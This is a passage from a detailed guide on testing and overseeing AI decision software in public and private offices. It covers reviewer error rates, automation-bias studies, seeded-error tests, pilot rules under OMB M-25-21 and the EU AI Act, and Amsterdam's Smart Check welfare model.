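An office therefore needs to measure two rates. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the *wrongful override rate*, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. If the software gets a share *e* of cases wrong, the share still wrong after review is

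*e*(1 − *d*) + *w*(1 − *e*).

Review reduces the number of errors only if *d*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewers in the example are 20 times as likely, so they barely meet the condition. Better software makes it harder to meet. If a new version gets only 10 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the same reviewers fix four errors and add about 20, so the office has 26 errors instead of 10.

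The formula counts all errors equally, which may not match the harm they do. If reviewers save 20 people from wrongly losing a benefit but mistakenly approve 19 who don't qualify, the agency may consider their time well spent.

Wrongful overrides happen in practice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help in tasks where the people alone did better than the AI alone.

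### Reviewers who follow the software

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased recommendations affect the people who receive them. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, with help from simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the models favoured particular races. Participants with no AI or a neutral one picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants with a biased model chose the favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time, according to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace questions. Even a moderately biased model shifted people's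 choices, HR Dive reported.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single recommendation was a mistake that a reviewer could have spotted. The bias became visible only when someone counted the choices, so a reviewer who checks one file at a time has little chance of noticing this kind of bias. But the result doesn't show that people would follow a biased model when it recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

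Recruiters may also check less when they know the software is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a model in which a reviewer either checks a case, which takes effort, or accepts the AI's answer. In a simplified version, checking always gives the right answer but takes effort equal to a fifth of the value she places on being right, so she checks only when she is less than 80 percent sure of the AI's answer. If the tool is right 75 percent of the time, she checks every case and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 85 percent of the time, she checks none and gets 15 percent of cases wrong.

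Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to get perfect predictions, an AI that was about 85 percent accurate, one that was about 75 percent accurate, or no AI. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

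Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, followed the recommendations less often and judged the applicants more accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale combining each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not for the interview decision alone. The result also came from only 81 recruiters, after Dell'Acqua excluded those who failed an attention check. The finding is therefore suggestive, but too weak to justify buying less accurate software.

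Some accounts exaggerate this finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In the paper, both groups with imperfect AI did better on average than the group without AI.

### Reviewers who follow their own preferences

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and paid the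 professionals according to how well their chosen applicants had done.

Some professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told the professionals who got advice which model it came from, and warned that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

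Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

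Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, not to automation bias. In their account, professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

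People in the Washington experiment followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did, perhaps because the candidates were equally qualified and participants had no reason to disagree with it. The European professionals saw each applicant's age, income, education and interview score, and many had firm views on which of these mattered.

Research on courts also shows that people often override software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of judges who receive risk scores for defendants. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no scores. In another study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used facts it lacked well, such as aggravating circumstances.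 Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted little.

### What recruiters added at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex improved on their software's results. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the share of women in the CV database who made each list by the share of men who did, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

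| List of candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates picked from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters could search for candidates themselves as well as accept or reject the software's proposals. Their picks from the recommended list were more balanced than the list itself, but slightly less balanced than those of recruiters who worked alone. Their own searches, which turned up candidates the recommender had left out, produced the best ratio. Reviewers in most admissions and benefits offices can't search this way, because they see only the files the software passes to them.

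The groups of candidates that recruiters looked at more closely were also more balanced. When recruiters consulted the recommendations, the ratio was 0.73 for the candidates they saw in a list, 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suspect that workload explains much of the month-to-month variation, since Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

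Recruiters chose when to consult the recommendations, often according to a job's industry and how difficult it seemed, and this choice could explain most of the difference between the two ways of working. The ratio for the software's top candidates was 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. The software's lists alone therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two sets of jobs, while the difference between the two ways of working was only 0.04 (0.063 in the paper's text, but 0.041 in its table). Jobindex could test this by deciding at random which jobs come with recommendations.

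The ratio also compares candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they suit the job. A balanced list could still be a poor one, although jobs with more balanced lists got very slightly more positive replies from candidates.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on a caseworker instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

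Green proposed moving scrutiny from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process. The agency couldn't cite human reviewers as a safeguard without evidence that they could catch the tool's errors.

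Reviewers may be less passive than Green's argument suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges treat risk scores as a shortcut, and one study they cite found that the scores' influence declined over time. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child protection call screeners wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, which probably helped.

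This evidence counters only part of the argument. Judges who often override a score aren't deferring to it, but in the randomised trial, having the score did not make their decisions more accurate. In an earlier laboratory study by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions did better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone.

Another reply is that human reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reason to give her someone to talk to, but it doesn't make the software safer for claimants who never ask to speak to a person.

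Some critics of current policy propose narrower changes than Green does. Walter (2023) argued that institutions should use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the given case. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests of human oversight. It described an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, also warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

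Green's demand for evidence seems right for any organisation, and meeting it need not cost much. His demand for public approval is harder to apply. It suits a benefits agency, whose claimants can't go elsewhere, better than a private employer, and approval could take months for each tool, while errors continued under the existing process.

### A seeded-error test

An office can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. The office needs to know the right answer for every file in the test, so the labelled files from the accuracy test are a good source.

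1. Collect wrong outputs of every type that matters, such as misread grades, invented facts and omissions. The system's own errors are best, because errors that testers make up may be too easy to spot.
2. Mix them with correct outputs at about the rate at which the software makes mistakes.
3. Give the files to the people who will do the job, with the usual screen, deadlines and targets.
4. Tell reviewers that the office runs such tests, but not when, or which files contain errors.
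5. Give the same files, without the AI's output, to a comparison group.
6. Calculate the detection rate and the wrongful override rate separately, and break both down by type of error and by applicant group.

The share of test files that contain errors matters because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory study of simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An office that puts an error in every second test file will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch when errors are rare.

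Mixing seeded errors with correct files at a realistic rate makes the test long. At an error rate of 5 percent, 60 seeded errors require 1,200 files. Ten reviewers would get 120 files each, including six with errors, and at five minutes a file each reviewer would need ten hours.

Suppose they catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 80 percent, so the office can't claim a true rate of at least 70 percent. The scholarship specification requires 80 out of 100 for this reason. The uncertainty is actually greater than this interval suggests, because a careless reviewer will miss several of the six errors she is given, and those misses aren't independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's results, the 60 errors provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 55 to 82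 percent.

Suppose also that the reviewers overturn 23 of the 1,140 correct outputs, or 2 percent, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 percent. Review then leaves 18 of the original errors and adds 23 new ones, so the total falls from 60 to 41.

The comparison group helps explain a poor result. If its members judge 54 of the 60 files correctly, and reviewers who saw the AI's output judge only 42 correctly, the wrong outputs probably misled some reviewers. If both groups do badly, the files are hard to judge, and reviewers need more information or training.

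Testers need more errors to measure differences in correction rates between applicant groups. If reviewers correct 24 of 30 errors that hurt men and 18 of 30 that hurt women, the gap is 20 percentage points but not statistically significant. The same gap would be significant with twice as many errors in each group. The test is more sensitive if it is paired, meaning that the tester puts the same error into two copies of a file, changes only the name, and gives the copies to different reviewers.

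The office shouldn't use such a test to rank its staff. If each reviewer is tested on only six errors, about a quarter of those who normally catch 70 percent of errors would catch three or fewer by chance.

Reviewers also need to be tested after they have got used to the software. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A test on the first morning would miss this effect, so reviewers should first work through several weeks of ordinary old files.

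If the reviewers fail the test, the office can give them more time or change how they work, then test them again. Until they pass, the office should treat the software as if nobody were checking it.

### Why an override rate proves little

Offices often report how many outputs their reviewers overturn, because the figure comes straight from the log. But three teams that each review the 1,000 cases from the opening example can have identical override rates and very different results:

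| Team | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct outputs overturned (of 950) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 39 | 0 | 3.9% | 11 |
| As in the opening example | 20 | 19 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Picks cases at random | 2 | 37 | 3.9% | 85 |

The judges in the randomised trial departed from the recommendations 30 percent of the time without a measurable effect on their error rates. Requiring a minimum number of overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by overriding the system at random.

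An override rate is still useful as an alarm. If it falls from 4 percent to 1 percent in a month and the software hasn't changed, someone should find out why.

### Arranging the review

The simplest way to keep the software from influencing a reviewer is to have her record her decision before she sees its output. This takes as long as working without AI, so it makes sense mainly where the software replaces a second reader. The scholarship screen could work this way, since one person has to read every application in full anyway. Elsewhere, an office could have reviewers decide before seeing the output on a random tenth of cases, and compare those decisions with the rest to see how much the software changes reviewers' decisions.

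Showing the AI's output first is faster, because the reviewer can go straight to the doubtful points. The effect of showing it first depends on what the reviewer can do next. At Jobindex, recruiters who saw the recommendations first could still search the whole database. A reviewer who sees only a score and an "approve" button can do little to check the score.

Showing reviewers evidence from the file helps them catch some errors. Purdue's essay-scoring model had to support each score with excerpts and give both good and bad points. Aggarwal and colleagues call the excerpts the most valuable design choice for human review, because the coordinator could scan the cited text instead of rereading the whole statement. Excerpts don't show what the model left out, so a test with planted errors should include plenty of omissions. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance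 only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided.

An office can also require reviewers to write down a reason. If it asks only when they override the software, agreeing is quicker, and tired reviewers will agree more. The office should ask for a reason in both cases and require it to mention something in the file that the AI didn't cite. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs which made people think before accepting the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs least, so an office that chooses software by asking staff which they prefer may well pick the wrong one.

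A second reader can help or do harm, depending on who may overrule the software. The table uses the rates from the opening example, on the assumption that readers make mistakes independently and a senior reader is always right.

| Rule for overturning an output | Errors left (of 50) | Cases for the senior reader |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 49 | 0 |
| Either of two readers can overturn | 56 | 0 |
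| Both readers must agree to overturn | 42 | 0 |
| One reader refers disagreements to the senior reader | 30 | 39 |
| Either of two readers refers disagreements to the senior reader | 18 | 70 |

If either reader can overturn an output, the second reader creates more errors than she removes. Referring disagreements to a senior reader works much better, because a mistaken override then takes up the senior reader's time instead of producing a wrong decision. In practice, two readers who look at the same misleading summary will often miss the same errors, so the second reader will help less than the table suggests.

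### The time each case gets

Purdue's coordinator finished her review of about 1,200 scored statements in about four hours. If she looked at every one, she spent an average of about 12 seconds on each. The statements were 500 to 2,000 words long, and even the shortest would take two minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

The reviewer worked in order of total score, so she probably spent longer on the strongest applicants. At two minutes each, she could read 120 statements in four hours, a tenth of the total. No one would then have read the other 1,080, including the weak-scoring statements on which the three models Purdue compared disagreed most. Aggarwal and colleagues call human review "non-negotiable" and say that without it the model's errors would carry through to the selection, but that may have happened anyway for applicants near the bottom of the list.

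Reading all 1,200 statements at an average of four minutes each would take 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. The old process also took several weeks, because the programme had to recruit and train a team of graders. An office that can't spare the time should say that software ranked the applicants whose statements nobody read.

A seeded-error test can show how much time reviewers need for each file. The office gives reviewers similar files with different time limits and compares the share of errors they catch. Suppose that on 1,000 files with 50 errors, reviewers catch 20 errors at two minutes a file and 38 at six minutes. The longer review takes 100 hours instead of 33, so each of the 18 additional errors takes about 3.7 extra hours to find. That is probably too long to spend finding a missing transcript that a clerk can correct later, but well worth spending to find an error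 that would take away someone's home care.

### Officials who say they can't review every case

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer has the resources, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges, inside a well-analysed network, and under continuous monitoring.

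Rojas was talking about AI agents in general, and his safeguards, which come from network security, limit what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach. If an agent correctly opened a claimant's file but misread her income and refused her claim, network monitoring would not reveal the mistake, so a benefits office would also need people to check a sample of decisions.

At the Department of Transportation, Ankur Saini wants to remove people from low-risk steps in inspections of trucking and bus companies because "otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor." He gives the example of an AI agent that asks a company for documents, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The agency he works with handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that many fraudulent companies escape them. Saini also said that the government has to be able to explain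 its decisions and that only "benign" ones are suitable to hand over to AI.

Other officials disagree. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy told the same conference that her office would never remove people from the process, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said that the agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people.

Reviewing each of 500,000 inspections for five minutes would take about 42,000 hours a year, or roughly 21 full-time staff. Checking a random sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours and would measure an error rate of 2 percent to within half a percentage point. But at that rate, the sample would contain only about 60 of the year's 10,000 or so errors. An agency can use sampling to decide when to stop using the software, but nearly all the individual mistakes would go uncorrected.

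Checking only a sample is therefore reasonable when the software requests documents from a company, as long as the company can easily point out a mistake and isn't automatically penalized for not replying. If the software can refuse a benefit or reject an applicant, an agency that can't review every case could at least have people review all the refusals.

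## Trial runs, approval and re-testing after changes

Software may pass every test on old files, but it has not yet handled a current case. An office can move from these tests to full use in four stages, each slightly riskier for applicants than the one before.

| Stage | Who decides | What the office learns | What it still can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Staff, who don't see the output | How the software copes with files as they arrive | How staff react to the output |
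| Limited pilot | Staff, who see the output and read the whole file | Whether real queues and deadlines weaken the review | Whether results are better than they would have been without the software |
| Randomised comparison | Staff, with the software's help on a random share of cases | What difference the software makes | Rare errors and slow changes |
| Staged use | Whoever the approval names, for a growing share of cases | How applicants and staff adapt | How rejected applicants would have done |

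### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the software processes live cases, and the office records its output but doesn't use it. Staff decide the cases as before. They must not see the output, because it could influence their decisions and spoil the comparison between the two.

Archived files are usually tidier than new ones because someone has already obtained any missing pages and replaced blurred scans. Shadow mode tests the software on files as they arrive, including the hundreds that may come in on the night of a deadline.

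Suppose the software and the staff each give a yes or no on 1,000 live applications and disagree on 90. A senior panel finds that the software was right on 50 of these and the staff on 40. The office should also check some of the 910 applications on which they agreed, since both can be wrong. If 3 of a random sample of 100 are wrong, about 27 of the 910 probably are too, so the software made roughly 67 errors and the staff 77. If the office checked only the disagreements, it would count 40 errors for the software and 50 for the staff, and overestimate the accuracy of both.

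Fraud and error checks need an extra step, because when staff approve a claim that the software flagged, nobody learns whether the flag was right unless someone investigates. The office can have experts examine a sample of flagged claims without any consequences for the claimants, as Amsterdam did.

### Pilots, and how they become permanent

In a limited pilot, staff see the system's output but must still read every file in full and make every decision. The office can check whether they keep reading in full when a recommendation is on the screen and the queue is growing. It can also run a seeded-error test, which plants errors to see whether staff catch them, as long as it uses invented files or stops each planted error before a notice goes out.

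For a US federal agency, a pilot of high-impact AI is exempt from the minimum practices in M-25-21. OMB sets four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

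The memorandum doesn't limit how many cases a pilot can cover or how many months it can last. An agency could run a tool on 5,000 claims for a year and still call that limited, although a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit in a pilot is no better off than one who loses it in full use. Outside a pilot, an agency without a waiver must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that this rule survived the change from President Biden's memorandum to President Trump's. An agency whose tool can't meet the practices therefore has a strong reason to keep calling it a pilot.

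A pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the evaluation is late, so the team extends the pilot by three months. Managers reassign the staff who used to do the work, and a year later the agency would have to hire people to return to the old process. To prevent this, the agency can set the software's access to expire on a fixed date, keep the old process staffed until then, and require the same approval for an extension as for a launch. It also shouldn't put the expected savings in its budget while the pilot is running.

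The EU sets firmer limits on trial runs. Article 60 of the AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III test it in real-world conditions before it goes on the market or into use. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is automatically approved unless national law provides otherwise. The provider must also register the test with the information listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration*, starting with a single EU-wide identification number for the test. The test may last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

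Participants must also give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the provider must first tell them about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. These rules protect applicants but can distort the results. If people with unusual careers are more likely to refuse, the test leaves out some of the applicants on whom the software is most likely to fail.

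Article 60 covers a provider that is still developing its system. A university that buys a finished product and pilots it on real applicants is usually already using it, so once the deployer's duties apply, the university will have to meet all of them from the first applicant.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often.

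City staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. But the training data were a poor match for real applications. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

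Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they bring in software. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

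Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

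Staff retrained the model with new weights. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, those with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less. Among the rest, the weights were reversed. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before it had any results from live use, the city claimed in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model could judge which applications to investigate better than a staff member.

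The live pilot took place between April and August 2023 (sources give different dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would fit a model trained on data in which suspicious cases were far too common. A higher cut-off might have solved that problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If men and women applied in equal numbers, it would take about 390 wrongful flags for a 22 percent difference to be statistically significant. Even with 240 wrongful flags among the 1,600 applicants, the city couldn't have been confident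 that the difference was real.

Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It's hard to tell which account is right because the pilot had no proper comparison group. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Pulitzer Center reported that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but this may refer to the step the city described in the register, in which an employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If the city had sent a random half of the applications through the old process, it could have compared the two methods over the same months.

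Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test for about another year, but he accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

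### Did the testing work?

Smart Check was arguably a success for testing. The city measured its existing process, looked for bias before it could harm anyone, ran a short pilot, published what it was doing and stopped when the results were poor. MiDAS and Robodebt harmed far more people before anyone stopped them.

Critics think the city should never have started. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to drop the model. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off. He also objected to judging people by data on other people's past behaviour, and asked why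 the city didn't build a model to find residents who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

The results support de Zwart's warning about reweighting, at least for parents. They can't settle his objection to the whole idea, because no error rate would show whether it is right to investigate people based on such predictions. The city could have put that question to its elected council in 2021, but council members learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start.

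Stopping the model did not remove the bias, however, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city stopped the model over its bias and had no comparable plan to correct the caseworkers' bias. But bias in an existing process is a reason to fix that process, and doesn't by itself justify replacing it with a model that is no better.

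### A randomised trial of AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a test with a comparison group, which Amsterdam lacked. Jabarian and Henkel worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions to test an AI agent the firm had built to interview job applicants by voice. The firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

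*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which applicants who had passed through an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI agent or a choice between the two. The experiment randomised 67,056 applications, and the main results compare the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or to the AI. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews, looked at applicants' standardised test scores and decided whom to hire.

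Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a human. They were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be in the job after 30 days, according to the 2025 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The last two figures are for all applicants, so the 17 percent increase reflects the larger number who started work. Among those who started, nearly the same share of each group stayed for 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the new workers' productivity.

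The researchers attribute the gains to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information. Professional recruiters had predicted different results, which is a good reason to run a trial rather than only ask experts. The trial also exposed problems that a test on old files would have missed. Technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

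The main results are averages, so they don't show whether the AI interviews were fair to different groups. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants would each get 900 offers after human interviews, but after AI interviews one would get 1,166 and the other 850. Total offers would rise by 12 percent, but the second group would be worse off than with human interviews and have an impact ratio of 0.73. An office that copies the experiment should compare offers by group and check whether the technical faults were more common among people with certain accents or speech impairments. It can't use these results to justify software that scores applicants, because the AI only gathered information for human recruiters.

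An office that can't randomise individual applicants can randomise by week or branch instead, but it will usually need more cases. If the comparison goes well, it can extend the software in steps, for example to 10 percent of cases, then 30 percent, then nearly all. Wide use brings out slow changes, such as applicants learning to write for the software and reviewers no longer reading closely. The office should keep a random 5 percent of cases on the old process for comparison.

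### The approval file

The approval file contains the specification, every test result (including failed attempts), the system's known limits and an independent reviewer's comments. It should identify the exact model version, prompt, settings and cut-off, because the approval covers only those. Finally, a named person signs to accept the risk.

Under M-25-21, the independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have been involved in developing the system. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the impact assessment. The agency must show any comments to the person who accepts the risk, but OMB doesn't require the agency to resolve them. The reviewer should also open some of the test files, because a reviewer who reads only the project team's summary is in much the same position as an admissions reader who sees only the AI's summary.

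OMB encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by an official who is accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. This makes it harder to blame a caseworker later, but that official often wants the savings the AI is expected to bring, so someone else still needs the power to refuse approval.

For the scholarship screen described earlier, a completed file might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
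|---|---|
| False rejections | Pass: 9 of 200 eligible applicants (limit 11) |
| Gap between groups | Pass: 1 percentage point, from 12 of 200 eligible men and 10 of 200 eligible women (limit 5 points) |
| Workload | Pass: 64 of 500 files went to the senior readers (limit 100) |
| Reviewer detection | Fail: readers caught 66 of 100 seeded errors (minimum 80) |
| Known limits | The software wrongly rejected 4 of the 10 eligible applicants who sent scanned transcripts, so a second person must read these applications |
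| Independent reviewer's comments | The true gap between men and women could be as large as 5.5 points. Readers saw the software's answer before they gave their own |
| Decision | The registrar refuses deployment |
| Risk accepted by | Nobody, since the head of scholarships signs only if the registrar approves |

The project team could fairly argue against this refusal that the university would lose fewer eligible applicants with the software than the 3 percent it loses with two human readers. If the software wrongly rejects 4.5 percent of eligible applicants and readers miss 34 percent of those errors, the loss is about 1.5 percent. But this assumes that readers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. If both true rates were at the bad end of their confidence intervals, the loss would be about 3.7 percent. The university also fixed its pass marks in advance so that arguments like this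 one wouldn't sway it after it saw the results.

The university still has several choices. It could repeat the test with the software's answer hidden until readers have recorded their own. With one error in every 20 files, a test with 100 seeded errors requires 2,000 files. Reading them would take about 333 hours, two thirds of the time the software was supposed to save in a year. The readers might well fail again. In the baseline test, when one reader wrongly turned down an eligible applicant, the other did the same a quarter of the time. If readers likewise miss a quarter of the software's errors, they have about a one in seven chance of catching at least 80 of the 100.

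A better choice is to let the software replace the second reader only when it classifies an applicant as eligible. Otherwise, a second person reads the application without seeing the software's result. An eligible applicant is rejected only if the software and both readers all classify them as ineligible, so the risk of a wrongful rejection is no higher than it is now. If the software rejects about 1,750 of the 3,000 applications, the university saves roughly 210 hours a year instead of 500. This is a new design, so it needs its own specification and approval.

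The university could also give up the project, or a senior official could overrule the registrar and put the reasons in writing, but nobody should lower the pass mark to 66.

### What ends an approval

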